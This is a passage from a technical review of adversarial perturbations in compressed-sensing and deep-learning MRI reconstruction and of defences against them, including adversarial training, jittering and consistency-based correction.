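Each MRI measurement also captures one frequency, but these results assume nothing about the signal. Sparsity links the frequencies and would let a decoder detect some of the changes. The method also requires a lot of computation. Finding the surviving information is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist, and extracting that information requires a search for the signal that contradicts the fewest measurements. Halder and colleagues leave open how much of the surviving information l1 minimisation can recover.

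### False details in MRI

An l2 bound on the error, like an l2 budget, allows either a strong change in one spot or a faint change everywhere. In a 256 × 256 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, brightening a 5 × 5 patch by 0.2 gives an error with an l2 norm of 1, about the same as shifting every pixel by 1/255. Nobody would notice the shift, but a radiologist might mistake the patch for a lesion.

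Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, designed an attack to exploit this weakness. They reconstructed synthetic images of ellipses with a total variation penalty, which favours images made of flat regions by penalising the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. They then searched for a change to the k-space data, with a limited l2 norm, that altered the reconstruction as much as possible inside a disc of radius 5 pixels. They repeated the search with the disc at 64 positions per image and kept the perturbation that produced the largest change in any pixel.

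The reconstructions showed isolated spikes, often far brighter than anything in the original, at budgets from 0.5% to 8% of the length of the data. To check whether the decoder had just passed on a spike from the perturbation, the team also turned each perturbation into an image by setting the missing frequencies to zero. This image usually had a visible spike too, but it was several times smaller. The amplification below is the largest pixel change in the reconstruction divided by the largest pixel value in the perturbation image, averaged over 50 images at each budget from 0.5% to 10%.

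| Share of frequencies recorded | n/m | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9.4 | 8.1 to 9.8 |
| 17% | 6.0 | 5.6 to 6.9 |
| 32% | 3.1 | 3.0 to 3.6 |

Alaifari and colleagues attribute the match between the last two columns to the recovery guarantee. Suppose an attacker adds Ad to the measurements, where d is an image that is black except for one white pixel. The decoder then receives the measurements of x + d. This image is nearly as sparse as x, so a method that recovers all sufficiently sparse images must return it, including the white pixel. The perturbation has an l2 length of only √(m/n), and its zero-filled image has no pixel above m/n, so the amplification is at least n/m.

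An attacker needs to change the measurements only slightly. If the pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.3, the image has a length of about 77. When 17% of the frequencies are measured, an attacker can add a spike from black to white with a change of length 0.41, roughly 0.5% of the length of the data.

Alaifari and colleagues acknowledge that a single bright pixel would probably not mislead a radiologist. They argue that wider details are also possible, but the amplification they can guarantee shrinks as the detail spreads. For a uniform patch of 25 pixels, the guaranteed factor is n/m divided by 25, or 0.24 at the middle sampling rate, which is too small to ensure any amplification. The attacker can still insert the patch by adding its measurements to the data. Because A never lengthens a signal, brightening the patch by 0.2 requires a change of length at most 1, about 1.3% of the data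 in the same example. A decoder that would show a real patch of this kind from those measurements must also show the false one. The same search did less damage to two neural networks at budgets above 1%, though their training had made them less sensitive to fine detail.

### Whether the theorem covers real scans

For Fourier measurements, Candès and colleagues assume that the recorded frequencies are chosen uniformly at random. Their result covers signals with up to C · m/(log n)⁶ non-zero coefficients, for an unspecified constant C. For a 256 × 256 image and 17% of the frequencies, m/(log n)⁶ is about 0.006, so C would have to be about 170 for the result to cover even one non-zero coefficient. Alaifari and colleagues rely on a later result that requires only on the order of k · log n frequencies. However, that result applies to one fixed signal at a time, and the version they use assumes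 noiseless measurements.

MRI scanners don't sample frequencies uniformly at random. Alaifari and colleagues assume uniform random sampling in their proof, but in their experiments they sampled along straight lines through the centre of k-space, which records low frequencies densely and high ones thinly. Sampling the centre densely makes sense because most of an image's energy is there. But two sparse images that differ mainly in the unsampled high frequencies produce almost the same measurements, so by the midpoint argument no decoder can be stable for both.

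The guarantee also weakens when a single measurement closely resembles one of the building blocks in which the image is sparse. This happens with wavelets and frequency measurements, because coarse wavelets closely resemble low-frequency waves. In the extreme case, a completely flat image has only one nonzero coefficient in common wavelet systems and contains only one frequency. If a random selection misses that frequency, the image contributes nothing to the measurements.

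Checking whether a particular sampling pattern has the restricted isometry property is rarely practical. According to *Introduction to Compressed Sensing*, it essentially requires examining every set of k columns of the measurement matrix, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 columns out of 1,000. Researchers therefore search for damaging perturbations, which gives a lower bound on the worst possible error but no upper bound.

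## Are learned reconstruction methods less stable than sparse recovery?

Researchers who searched for damaging perturbations have reached opposite conclusions about the stability of neural networks. When each method is tested with an attack designed for it, networks trained on noisy measurements do about as well as sparse recovery. Other networks can be much more fragile. Networks also tend to fail differently, with errors that can look like real anatomy.

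### Instabilities in trained networks

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks. Four reconstruct MRI scans from between 15% and 60% of k-space. The other two are for computed tomography (CT), which combines X-ray views from many directions, and work from only 50 views. For a network f, the attack looked for a change r to the image x that maximises

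½‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The first term rewards a large change in the reconstruction, and the second penalises a large change in the image. The team searched over images, but for single-coil MRI with an l2 limit, this gives the attacker the same power as searching over measurements, as the calculation with orthonormal rows showed.

The attack on Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, ran for up to 6,000 steps and found almost invisible changes to the image that ruined the reconstruction. A clinician would probably reject the worst of these reconstructions. The team was more concerned about smaller perturbations from early in the search, which caused artefacts that could pass for real structures. The attack on AUTOMAP, a network for low-resolution brain scans, needed no more than 24 steps. A small heart symbol that the team had placed in the image gradually disappeared under what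 looked like ordinary scanner noise. A network for knee scans also produced misleading artefacts, while one of the CT networks was only moderately unstable.

The team then gave the same altered measurements to sparse recovery methods, and the reconstructions barely changed. The measurements therefore still contained enough information for a good reconstruction, and the networks caused the errors. But this doesn't show that sparse recovery is stable, because Antun and colleagues did not search for the perturbations that would harm those methods most.

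Antun and colleagues also tested whether the networks could reproduce small details such as letters and card symbols. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them, and an MRI network called DAGAN blurred them badly. Deep MRI reproduced them clearly, although its training scans contained nothing similar. The researchers noticed that networks that did very well in one of the two tests tended to do very badly in the other.

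### Attacks on both kinds of method

Genzel and colleagues objected that this comparison was one-sided and that its results were mostly pictures. The attack also had no fixed budget, so the size of a perturbation depended on λ and on when the search stopped. Genzel's team therefore ran their own attack, with a fixed l2 budget on the measurements, against both networks and total variation. Total variation is harder to attack because its reconstruction solves an optimisation problem and has no ready formula to differentiate. The team wrote out the solver's steps as one long calculation and differentiated through all of them.

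They trained more than 25 networks. The simplest removes artefacts from a crude reconstruction with a U-Net, a common design that shrinks an image in stages to capture its coarse structure, then enlarges it, restoring fine detail through shortcut connections. A more elaborate network, ItNet, alternates U-Nets with steps that make the image fit the measurements more closely.

The table gives average errors as a percentage of the image's l2 length. The noise level is the length of the perturbation as a percentage of the length of the measurements. The ellipses are synthetic, and the knee scans come from fastMRI, a large public collection of MRI data. In both cases the methods received about 17% of the frequencies.

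| Images | Noise | Total variation | U-Net | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses | None | 0.4% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Ellipses | 1%, worst case found | 4.3% | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| Ellipses | 8%, worst case found | 20.7% | 20.4% | 19.0% |
| Ellipses | 8%, random | 5.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Knees | None | 8.4% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| Knees | 2.5%, worst case found | 13.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% |

From clean measurements, total variation almost perfectly reconstructs the ellipses, which suit a method that favors flat regions. It remains more accurate than the networks under very weak attacks, but ItNet matches it at 1%. On the knee scans, the networks are slightly more accurate on clean measurements, and their lead is larger under the strongest attacks. Every method does much worse under worst-case noise than under random noise, so this weakness is not specific to networks.

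These results depend on the error measure. At 8% noise on the ellipses, total variation has the best SSIM (0.93, against 0.88 for ItNet and 0.85 for the U-Net), although its l2 error is the largest by a small margin. Genzel and colleagues explain that the attack on total variation creates isolated bright points, which hardly affect SSIM.

The l2 error can hide how far an attack moves the reconstruction. On the knee scans, the U-Net's error rose by 1.7 percentage points, so the reconstruction moved by at least 1.7% of the image's l2 norm on average. It moved by about 5.5% if the error added by the attack was perpendicular to the existing error, and could have moved by up to 18% if the attack largely replaced one error with another. Antun and colleagues mainly maximised this movement, whereas Genzel and colleagues maximised the distance from the true image. A network can therefore look unstable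 in Antun's tests and fairly robust in Genzel's.

The methods also fail differently. Under strong attacks, total variation blurred the knee scans until they resembled an oil painting, while the networks kept them sharp but added tiny vessel-like structures in the fat around the knee. On the ellipse images, ItNet's reconstructions contained false ellipses. Total variation produced the same false ellipses from the same altered measurements, so the attack had put them into the data. The perturbations designed for total variation did not transfer to the networks.

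Training noise explains part of the disagreement with Antun and colleagues. Genzel and colleagues added random noise to the measurements during training. When they left this noise out in a test with handwritten digits, ItNet's error rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise. They suspected that the networks in the earlier study had been trained without such noise. However, Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training data did include it, and AUTOMAP was among the networks that failed badly, so training with some noise evidently does not guarantee stability.

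A stable reconstruction doesn't protect software that reads the image, either. Genzel and colleagues connected a digit classifier to each reconstruction method and attacked the two together. With every method, small changes to the measurements made the classifier misclassify a 9 that was still clearly legible.

In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel also attacked each method separately, this time on ten fastMRI knee scans with 15 receiver coils and about a quarter of k-space. They compared four methods:

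- l1 minimisation with wavelets
- a U-Net
- the end-to-end variational network (E2E-VarNet), which was then the most accurate network on fastMRI and also includes steps that enforce agreement with the measurements
- ConvDecoder, a network without training data, whose weights the computer fits to each new scan and whose structure favours natural-looking images

All four methods were sensitive to small perturbations. The team then tested every perturbation on every method. Perturbations designed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on l1 minimisation, and vice versa. This explains why Antun and colleagues, who had tested sparse recovery only with perturbations designed for networks, found it almost unaffected.

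ConvDecoder did slightly better and E2E-VarNet slightly worse, but Darestani and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because no search is certain to find the worst perturbation, and it may come closer for one method than for another. They also needed a different search for the untrained methods. The same caution applies to the small differences in the table above.

### When accuracy forces instability

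*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling et al., 2020) explains why a method that recovers fine detail may have to be unstable. The kernel of A is the set of changes to the image that leave the measurements unchanged. In the simple MRI model, these changes consist entirely of frequencies that the scanner skipped. Problems arise when a method accurately recovers two images whose difference is close to the kernel.

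Let x and x′ be two images at a distance D from each other, and let their measurements differ by h. Suppose a method Ψ reconstructs each image to within t. The direct route from x to x′ can't be longer than a detour through the two reconstructions, so

D ≤ ‖x − Ψ(Ax)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖

The first and last terms are at most t each. The two reconstructions are therefore at least D − 2t apart, although their inputs differ by only h. It follows that the Lipschitz constant of Ψ, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change, is at least

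(D − 2t) / h

For a distance of 1, an error of 0.1 and measurements that differ by 0.01, this gives (1 − 0.2)/0.01 = 80. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can replace the measurements of x with those of x′, and the reconstruction will then be within 0.1 of x′. If x′ contains a lesion and x does not, the patient appears to have a lesion, and swapping x and x′ hides a real one.

The derivation uses only the triangle inequality, so, like the midpoint argument, it applies to any method that is accurate on both images.

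Sparse recovery avoids the problem when the matrix keeps sparse images well apart, as the stable recovery theorem requires. With an isometry constant of 0.2, the measurements of two such images differ by at least 0.89D, so the lower bound can't exceed 1.12. But the theorem guarantees accurate recovery only for images that are close to sparse. A network can learn from its training scans to recover other images too, and some of these may have almost identical measurements. This could be why Deep MRI reproduced unfamiliar symbols so well and was so sensitive to tiny perturbations, though six networks are too few to establish a trade-off.

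The bound also drops to zero if the method returns the average of x and x′ for both images, which makes t equal to 0.5. An attacker then gains nothing by swapping the measurements, but the detail is blurred in every scan. Training with noise much larger than h pushes a network towards this compromise, because the noisy measurements no longer show which image they came from. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) reaches the compatible conclusion that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is high, but often can't produce highly accurate solutions when there is even a little noise.

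A Lipschitz constant of 80 also doesn't mean that every small change grows 80-fold. The reconstruction must change steeply somewhere between the measurements of x and those of x′, but that could be too far from x for an attacker with a budget of 0.001 to reach. The constant also doesn't measure how often damaging measurements occur. According to Buğday and colleagues, a later version of Gottschling's paper proves that hallucinations have a non-zero probability, but this probability could be very small.

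Genzel and colleagues found some experimental support for the role of the kernel. When they replaced their star-shaped sampling pattern with the parallel lines that fastMRI normally uses, attacks caused more visible line-shaped artefacts in reconstructions from both total variation and a network, even though the new pattern recorded more frequencies (23% instead of 17%). With parallel lines, certain vertical features of the image lie closer to the kernel, so a small change to the measurements can add or remove them. The comparison is not exact because the scans in the two tests also differed in quality.

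### Inserting a false line

The attacks so far aimed for the largest possible change or error. In February 2026, Buğday and colleagues gave the attacker a specific goal, the false white line mentioned in the first section. They first drew a short line in the centre of the clean reconstruction to create a target picture. The attack then minimised the sum of two averages:

- the mean squared difference from the target picture at the pixels of the line
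- the mean squared difference from the clean reconstruction everywhere else

The attacker doesn't need a fully sampled scan for comparison. The attack started from random values and took 150 steps of 10⁻⁷ within the budget of 10⁻⁶ given earlier. It altered only the real parts of the complex k-space values. The targets were existing trained versions of the U-Net and E2E-VarNet.

The table compares the clean and attacked versions of each scan, first as zero-filled inputs and then as reconstructions. NRMSE is the root-mean-square difference between two images, divided by the overall size of the pixel values. All figures are averages.

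| Network | Scans | PSNR, inputs | PSNR, reconstructions | NRMSE, inputs | NRMSE, reconstructions | SSIM, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Knee, single coil | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| U-Net | Knee, several coils | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| U-Net | Brain, several coils | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet | Knee, several coils | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
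| E2E-VarNet | Brain, several coils | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

For the U-Net on brain scans, PSNR falls by almost 36 dB from input to reconstruction. If both PSNR values use the same peak value, the typical pixel difference is about 60 times larger in the reconstruction than in the input. E2E-VarNet did much better on the same scans, with a factor of about 8. Which network looks more stable on the knee scans depends on the metric, because E2E-VarNet has better PSNR and SSIM but worse NRMSE.

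A short line can't account for an NRMSE of 0.76, so the attack must have damaged much of the picture. Buğday and colleagues describe distortions far from the line, some of which look like extra folds in the brain or change the shape of the knee joint. But they also call the attack successful because the quantity it minimises was almost always 10⁻⁸ or less. That quantity is a squared difference in pixel values, so it is negligible only if typical pixel values are much larger than 10⁻⁴. If it were negligible, the picture outside the line would hardly have changed. The experiment therefore demonstrates severe damage more clearly than precise control over the result.

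The published pseudocode also limits the real part of each altered k-space value to between 0 and 1, which would set every negative value to zero. K-space normally contains many negative values, so this step alone could exceed the budget by a wide margin. The inputs match closely, which suggests that the scores do not include such a change. The team has released its code, so others can check this.

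Buğday and colleagues regard their findings as contradicting those of Genzel and colleagues, but the two studies are hard to compare. Genzel and colleagues trained their own networks with added noise and measured errors against the true image, while Buğday and colleagues used existing networks and measured the change from the clean reconstruction. Buğday and colleagues also never attacked a classical method, so their study shows that two widely used networks can fail badly, but not that sparse recovery would have done better. None of the four studies attacked a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that builds an image by removing noise in many small steps.

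They did use total variation to test whether a defender could detect the attack. The defender has only the k-space data, so the team reconstructed each scan twice, once with the network and once with total variation, and measured how closely the two images agreed. A false line in only one image should reduce the agreement, but PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM had almost the same range for clean and attacked scans, even though the attack was not designed to avoid this check. The two methods probably differ so much on clean scans that the attack adds little. Comparing the images only around a suspicious detail might work better, but the defender would have to know where to look, and total variation can produce false spikes of its own.

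### Scanner noise and deliberate tampering

Buğday and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone, but their attack doesn't establish this because it selects every change for its effect. Genzel and colleagues tested random noise directly and found it far less harmful. At a noise level of 8% on the ellipses, the U-Net's error was 3.7% with random noise, compared with 20.4% in the worst case they found.

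The number of measurements explains much of this difference. Random noise spreads over all the measurements, of which the knee scans in that study had 17,178, so on average only about 1/131 of the noise's length points in any one direction. If a method amplifies changes 80-fold in a single direction, random noise of length 1 produces a change of only about 0.6 from that direction. Ordinary noise would be more dangerous if there were thousands of such directions.

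Real scans are also affected by problems that are neither random nor deliberate. Darestani and colleagues list failed coils, magnet drift and patient movement. They did not simulate these problems, but they tested the methods on unfamiliar scans. The networks and l1 minimisation lost similar amounts of accuracy when moved from one collection of knee scans to another, or from knees to brains. In 22 scans with real injuries or disease, E2E-VarNet recovered the affected areas best and l1 minimisation worst. The networks therefore seem to be the better choice for small details when there is no attacker.

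A network with a lower average error may not be safer. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or software using the image. Radiologists know the streaks and blurring that older methods produce and can allow for them, but a plausible false structure may be impossible to identify without a reference image from a complete scan. Granstedt and colleagues therefore argue that a device using AI could lead to worse outcomes for patients even if it made fewer harmful errors. They illustrate this with a hypothetical diagram, not patient data, so how often it happens remains unknown.

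Deliberate tampering requires access to the scanner's software or the raw data. Darestani and colleagues point out that a scanner is a closed system, normally with no adversary inside. A contributor to a shared research dataset could also tamper with the data, and Buğday and colleagues assume in their detection test that an attacker has contaminated part of a dataset.

In a hospital, a person with that much access might also be able to edit the finished image, which is simpler and requires no knowledge of the reconstruction method. Changing k-space makes more sense if the attacker can reach only the raw data, or expects someone to check the image by repeating the reconstruction. If that check used a different method, the attacker would have to fool both. The perturbations that Darestani and colleagues designed for the U-Net had only a mild effect on l1 minimisation.

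## How can reconstruction from measurements be made more robust?

Most defences make a reconstruction method less sensitive to its measurements, which limits an attack but usually loses some fine detail. A newer approach leaves the network unchanged and checks each scan for contradictions. Both can greatly reduce the damage, but neither can remove a false detail if the altered measurements match a plausible image.

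### Training on worst-case measurements

In adversarial training, developers attack a network while it learns. Raj and colleagues adapted this to reconstruction by attacking the measurements. Ideally, training would minimise the average over all images x of

‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ · max ‖f(Ax + δ) − x‖²

where f is the network and the maximum covers every δ with an l2 size of at most ε. The first term rewards accuracy on clean measurements, the second rewards accuracy under the worst attack, and λ sets the balance.

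The effect is easiest to follow for a linear decoder, f(y) = By, and a simplified attacker who must use the same δ for every image. Assume that the entries of x are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The terms that multiply δ by x then average out, which leaves

(1 + λ)‖BA − I‖² + λε²‖B‖²

In the first term, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In the second, ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B stretches any input, so the attack acts as a penalty on the decoder's largest gain.

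Let sᵢ be the singular values of A and qᵢ the decoder's gain in the matching directions. Apart from a constant, the problem becomes to minimise

Σ(1 − qᵢsᵢ)² + h · (max qᵢ)², with h = λε²/(1 + λ)

An exact inverse uses qᵢ = 1/sᵢ, so the smallest singular values need the largest gains, which the penalty reduces. The best decoder uses 1/sᵢ where that is below a certain ceiling and the ceiling otherwise. If the ceiling affects only the smallest singular value s, setting the derivative to zero gives a ceiling of s/(s² + h).

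The earlier two-number example shows the drawback. The instrument records the first number unchanged and multiplies the second by r. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, h is 0.005.

| r | Gain, exact inverse | Gain, robust decoder | Error from adding 0.1 to the second measurement, exact inverse | Same attack, robust decoder | Share of the true second number returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.44 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 89% |
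| 0.05 | 20 | 6.67 | 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.96 | 10 | 0.20 | 2% |

At r = 0.01 the robust decoder has practically given up on the second number, even when nobody attacks.

Raj and colleagues use the same formula for the limit as r approaches zero, but it stops applying once h exceeds r − r². The formula would then put the second gain below the gain required for the first number, which brings no further benefit because only the largest gain counts. With r = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, the formula gives a second gain of 0.50, while the optimum is a gain of 0.99 for both numbers.

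A real attacker can also choose a different δ for each image and align it with an error the decoder already makes, which the theorem doesn't cover. For deep networks, Raj and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a generator that produces a perturbation from an image's measurements. They used a generator because running PGD on every image in every round of training would have been very slow. The two networks train in turns, the generator to increase the reconstruction error and the main network to reduce it. In the first rounds, the main network trains only on clean measurements, because attacks on an untrained network don't help it learn.

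They tested the result on handwritten digits (100 measurements of 784 pixels) and on photographs of faces (1,000 measurements of 12,288 values), and used gradient search to find the attacks. At every budget tested, the adversarially trained network had a lower worst-case error than an ordinarily trained network, one trained with a penalty on large weights, and a Parseval network, whose training discourages each layer from enlarging changes.

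With random Gaussian measurements, the new network was also more accurate without an attack, and its lead stayed about the same as the attack budget grew, so much of the benefit was probably better general accuracy. The cosine measurements, which are less well conditioned, give clearer evidence of robustness because the networks were almost equal on clean data and the new network's lead grew with the budget. Neither test showed a loss of clean accuracy, but training a second network takes extra computation.

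### Adding random noise

Jittering makes a network more robust without searching for harmful perturbations. Developers add fresh Gaussian noise to the measurements in every round of training, and the network learns to return the clean image. In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) proved that this is the best possible linear defence in one simple case, where the instrument records the whole signal (A = I) and the signal lies in a known subspace.

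The best decoder discards everything outside the subspace and multiplies the rest by a factor α. An attacker does most damage by pushing in the direction of the existing error, so for signals with many dimensions the worst squared error is about

(√((1 − α)² + α²v) + αε)²

Take v = 0.1 and ε² = 0.3. Without an attack, the best α is 1/(1 + v), or 0.91. Under attack, the best α is 0.73. Changing α from 0.91 to 0.73 lowers the worst-case error from 0.64 to 0.57 but raises the clean error from 0.091 to 0.125. Jittering with noise of energy w inside the subspace gives α = 1/(1 + v + w), so w = 0.26 produces exactly the robust decoder.

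For other measurement matrices, jittering gives gains of s/(s² + c), with the same constant c for every singular value s. Like the decoder of Raj and colleagues, this mainly suppresses directions with small singular values. It also slightly lowers all the other gains, and Krainovic and colleagues found in simulations that the result is usually close, but not equal, to the best linear defence.

Their experiments with U-Nets support this. When the task was to remove noise from photographs, jittering protected the networks as well as adversarial training did. For knee scans reconstructed from a quarter of k-space, jittering clearly reduced the worst-case error, but by less than adversarial training did. The largest attacks on the scans had 3% of the energy of the measurements, or about 17% of their Euclidean norm.

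Jittering takes about as long as ordinary training, whereas adversarial training multiplies the training time by the number of search steps. Jittering also makes images smoother, especially with the stronger noise needed against larger attacks, and developers have to tune the noise level. Krainovic and colleagues mention a deblurring network that remained sensitive despite training with noise at a constant level, much as AUTOMAP did in tests by Antun and colleagues.

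SMUG (smoothed unrolling) also adds noise when the network is in use. It applies to unrolled networks, also called unfolding networks, which copy a fixed number of rounds of an iterative solver. Each round improves the fit to the measurements, then cleans the image with a small denoising network. SMUG gives the denoiser several copies of the image, each with different random noise, and averages the results.

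Averaging a denoiser's output over noisy copies of its input makes the output change more gradually. Suppose a denoiser returns 0 for inputs below a threshold and 1 above it, so an arbitrarily small change to an input near the threshold can flip the output. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the averaged output rises with a slope of at most 4, so an attack of size 0.01 changes it by at most 0.04. But averaging also blurs real edges and multiplies the denoising work by the number of copies.

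In *Training-Free Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based MRI Reconstruction*, Saberi, Zhang and Akcakaya (2025) compared SMUG with adversarial training on attacked scans. SMUG reached a PSNR of 28.2 dB on knees and 29.7 dB on brains, while adversarial training reached 34.0 dB on both. They ran SMUG themselves as a competitor to their own method, so SMUG's developers might have obtained better results.

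### Restricting the network

Developers can also build stability into the network's structure. According to the review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), constraining the network to be convex or monotone makes reconstruction more robust. For example, if the penalty R(x) is convex, the function the solver minimises has no separate local minima, so a small change in the measurements can't make the solution jump from one to another. Convexity also limits the kinds of images the penalty can favour. A later method applies the monotone constraint only near realistic images, and the review reports better robustness without a loss of performance.

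FIRENETs, a family of networks by Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, are mathematically proven to be stable, and Buğday and colleagues note that developers can train them efficiently. Like any stable decoder, however, they have to blur or omit details that barely affect the measurements.

A generative prior replaces sparsity with a trained generator G, which turns a short code z into an image. Reconstruction means searching for the code that brings AG(z) closest to the measurements y. In *Generative Model Adversarial Training for Deep Compressed Sensing*, Esmaeili (2021) trained generators so that small changes to z would have little effect on AG(z). The training penalises layers that stretch their inputs and also penalises the part of the last layer's output that A can measure.

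On small colour photographs with 80% of the values recorded, the loss under attack fell by 39%, from 0.138 to 0.084, while the clean loss rose by 4%. On handwritten digits, the strongest setting lowered the loss under attack by only 6% and raised the clean loss by 10%. The attack was weak because it tried many directions and kept the most damaging one, without using gradients.

A more basic problem is that Esmaeili defends against changes to the code z, but an attacker normally changes the measurements. Suppose a certain change to z alters the image by 1 and its measurements by 0.5. If training reduces the change in the measurements to 0.1 while the image still changes by 1, an attacker needs to alter the measurements by only 0.1 to make the search settle on the other image. The penalty on the last layer encourages this because it moves differences between images into the kernel of A.

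### A guarantee for unfolding networks

Unfolding networks are easier to analyse than most because their layers follow a known algorithm. *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) studied ADMM-DAD, which unfolds a solver for sparse recovery. Each of its L layers applies a linear map followed by soft thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. ADMM-DAD learns its transform from data instead of using a fixed one such as wavelets. The learned transform turns n pixels into N coefficients, where N is larger than n.

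The guarantee bounds the adversarial generalisation error, the gap between the average error under attack on the s training images and on new images. Kouni derives the bound from the adversarial Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks can fit random signs. Each output value on the attacked training data is assigned a random +1 or −1, and the transform is chosen so that the outputs correlate best with these signs. The complexity is the average of this best correlation over the random signs. A family of networks that can match random signs well can also memorise its training data. If the average correlation is low, the error on new images can't be much larger than the training error.

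The resulting bound grows roughly as

√(N · L · log(1 + ε) / s)

At this rate, the gap would grow 3.1-fold as ε rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and 2.7-fold from 0.1 to 1. For a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, the measured gap grew 2.3-fold and 2.8-fold over the same ranges.

The bound is much less informative about the size of the gap. The rough formula gives zero when there is no attack, which can't be right for a network trained on finitely many images. The full theorem contains a term that remains without an attack, but its leading factor, √(Nn/s), is about 14.5 in this experiment, while the measured gaps were at most 0.00012.

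A small gap also doesn't mean a small error, because a network can do equally badly on old and new images. The theorem covers only attacks that take a single step of length ε along the gradient. If the error first rises in one direction but reaches a higher peak in another, a single step misses that peak, while an attack with many steps and several starting points may find it. Kouni tried PGD with ten steps and saw similar growth, but did not prove a bound for it. The proof also assumes that the gradient never becomes very small.

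Kouni trained a separate network for each attack size, ε. Training for ε = 1 instead of ε = 0.01 raised the error without an attack from 0.019 to 0.026. It raised the error under an attack of the size used in training from 0.020 to 0.034. The smallest attack, ε = 0.01, was very weak compared with the random noise already in the experiment. That noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of 256 measurements, giving it a typical length of 0.16, or 16 times the attack's.

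ADMM-DAD also beat ISTA-net, an unfolding network whose learned transform has only as many coefficients as the image has pixels. But at an ε of 0.01, their clean errors were close, at 0.019 and 0.021. At an ε of 1, ISTA-net had the same error of 0.229 with and without the attack, so its training had probably failed, and the large difference between the networks is weak evidence that ADMM-DAD is more robust.

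### Checking and correcting a scan

A hospital can't easily retrain the network inside a scanner, so a defence that works on networks that are already trained would be more practical. Buğday and colleagues could not reliably detect their attack with PSNR, NRMSE or SSIM. They suggest using the attack to produce many false details and training a detector on them, although this detector might miss other kinds of attack.

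Saberi and colleagues instead compare the network with itself:

1. The network reconstructs an image from the recorded lines of k-space.
2. A computer simulates a second scan of that image, which records different lines.
3. The same network reconstructs an image from the simulated scan.
4. The computer checks whether this second image agrees with the lines recorded in the real scan.

The method relies on unrolled networks keeping their output consistent with the recorded data, so an attack mostly damages the lines that the scanner skipped. The simulated scan includes some of those lines, so the damage spreads through the second reconstruction and shows up as a mismatch in step 4.

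Saberi and colleagues propose a detector that raises an alarm when the mismatch exceeds a threshold. Their main method corrects the scan. It uses PGD, the same algorithm an attacker would use to increase the damage, to search a small region around the suspicious input for the version with the smallest mismatch. This doesn't require knowing the attacker's budget, because the search can start with a large region and shrink it.

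When attacked scans sampled a quarter of k-space, the corrected images reached 35.1 dB for knees and 36.4 dB for brains. Adversarial training scored lower and blurred the images. Combining the two methods raised the knee result to 36.6 dB but lowered the brain result to 35.6 dB. In a 2026 conference paper, *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, the team also applied the method to impulse noise, a fault in raw data related to herringbone artefacts.

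Correction was also tested against an adaptive attacker. To compute gradients through the defence, this attacker has to write out the defence's search as a fixed number of steps. The table gives the PSNR on 75 knee slices.

| Attack | No defence | Correction with the same number of steps | Correction run until it converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adaptive | 16.2 dB | – | 34.7 dB |
| Adaptive, 10 steps | 19.2 dB | 29.5 dB | 34.3 dB |
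| Adaptive, 25 steps | 19.3 dB | 32.8 dB | 34.2 dB |
| Adaptive, 50 steps | 20.0 dB | 33.4 dB | 34.1 dB |
| Adaptive, 100 steps | 21.0 dB | 33.8 dB | 34.0 dB |

The adaptive attacks reduced the full defence's performance by at most 0.7 dB. But the attacker maximised the damage to the uncorrected image plus the mismatch left after correction. A more dangerous attacker would directly maximise the error in the corrected image and try to keep the mismatch small. The table therefore doesn't show how the method would perform against the strongest adaptive attack. It also covers only correction, not whether an adaptive attacker could avoid the alarm.

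According to Saberi and colleagues, correction stops after one step on a clean scan and doesn't reduce image quality. Against the adaptive attacks, it took 100 to 119 steps on average. With three simulated scans per step, this requires at least 400 network runs per slice, plus the gradient computations.

They argue that an attacker can fool the check only by making the two reconstructions agree, in which case the first one must be good. This doesn't follow if the attacker adds the measurements of a realistic false lesion to the data. The network would reconstruct the lesion, the simulated scan would record it, and the second reconstruction would show it again. For a small, faint detail like the brightened patch in the earlier example, a change of around 1% of the length of the data can be enough.

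## Does compressing an image before classification remove an attack?

Compression often defeats an attack designed for the classifier alone. An attacker who also accounts for the compression step can usually restore most of the attack's effect. Codecs that fill in realistic texture resist these attacks best. However, classifiers trained to resist attacks do better without a codec.

### How rounding removes a perturbation

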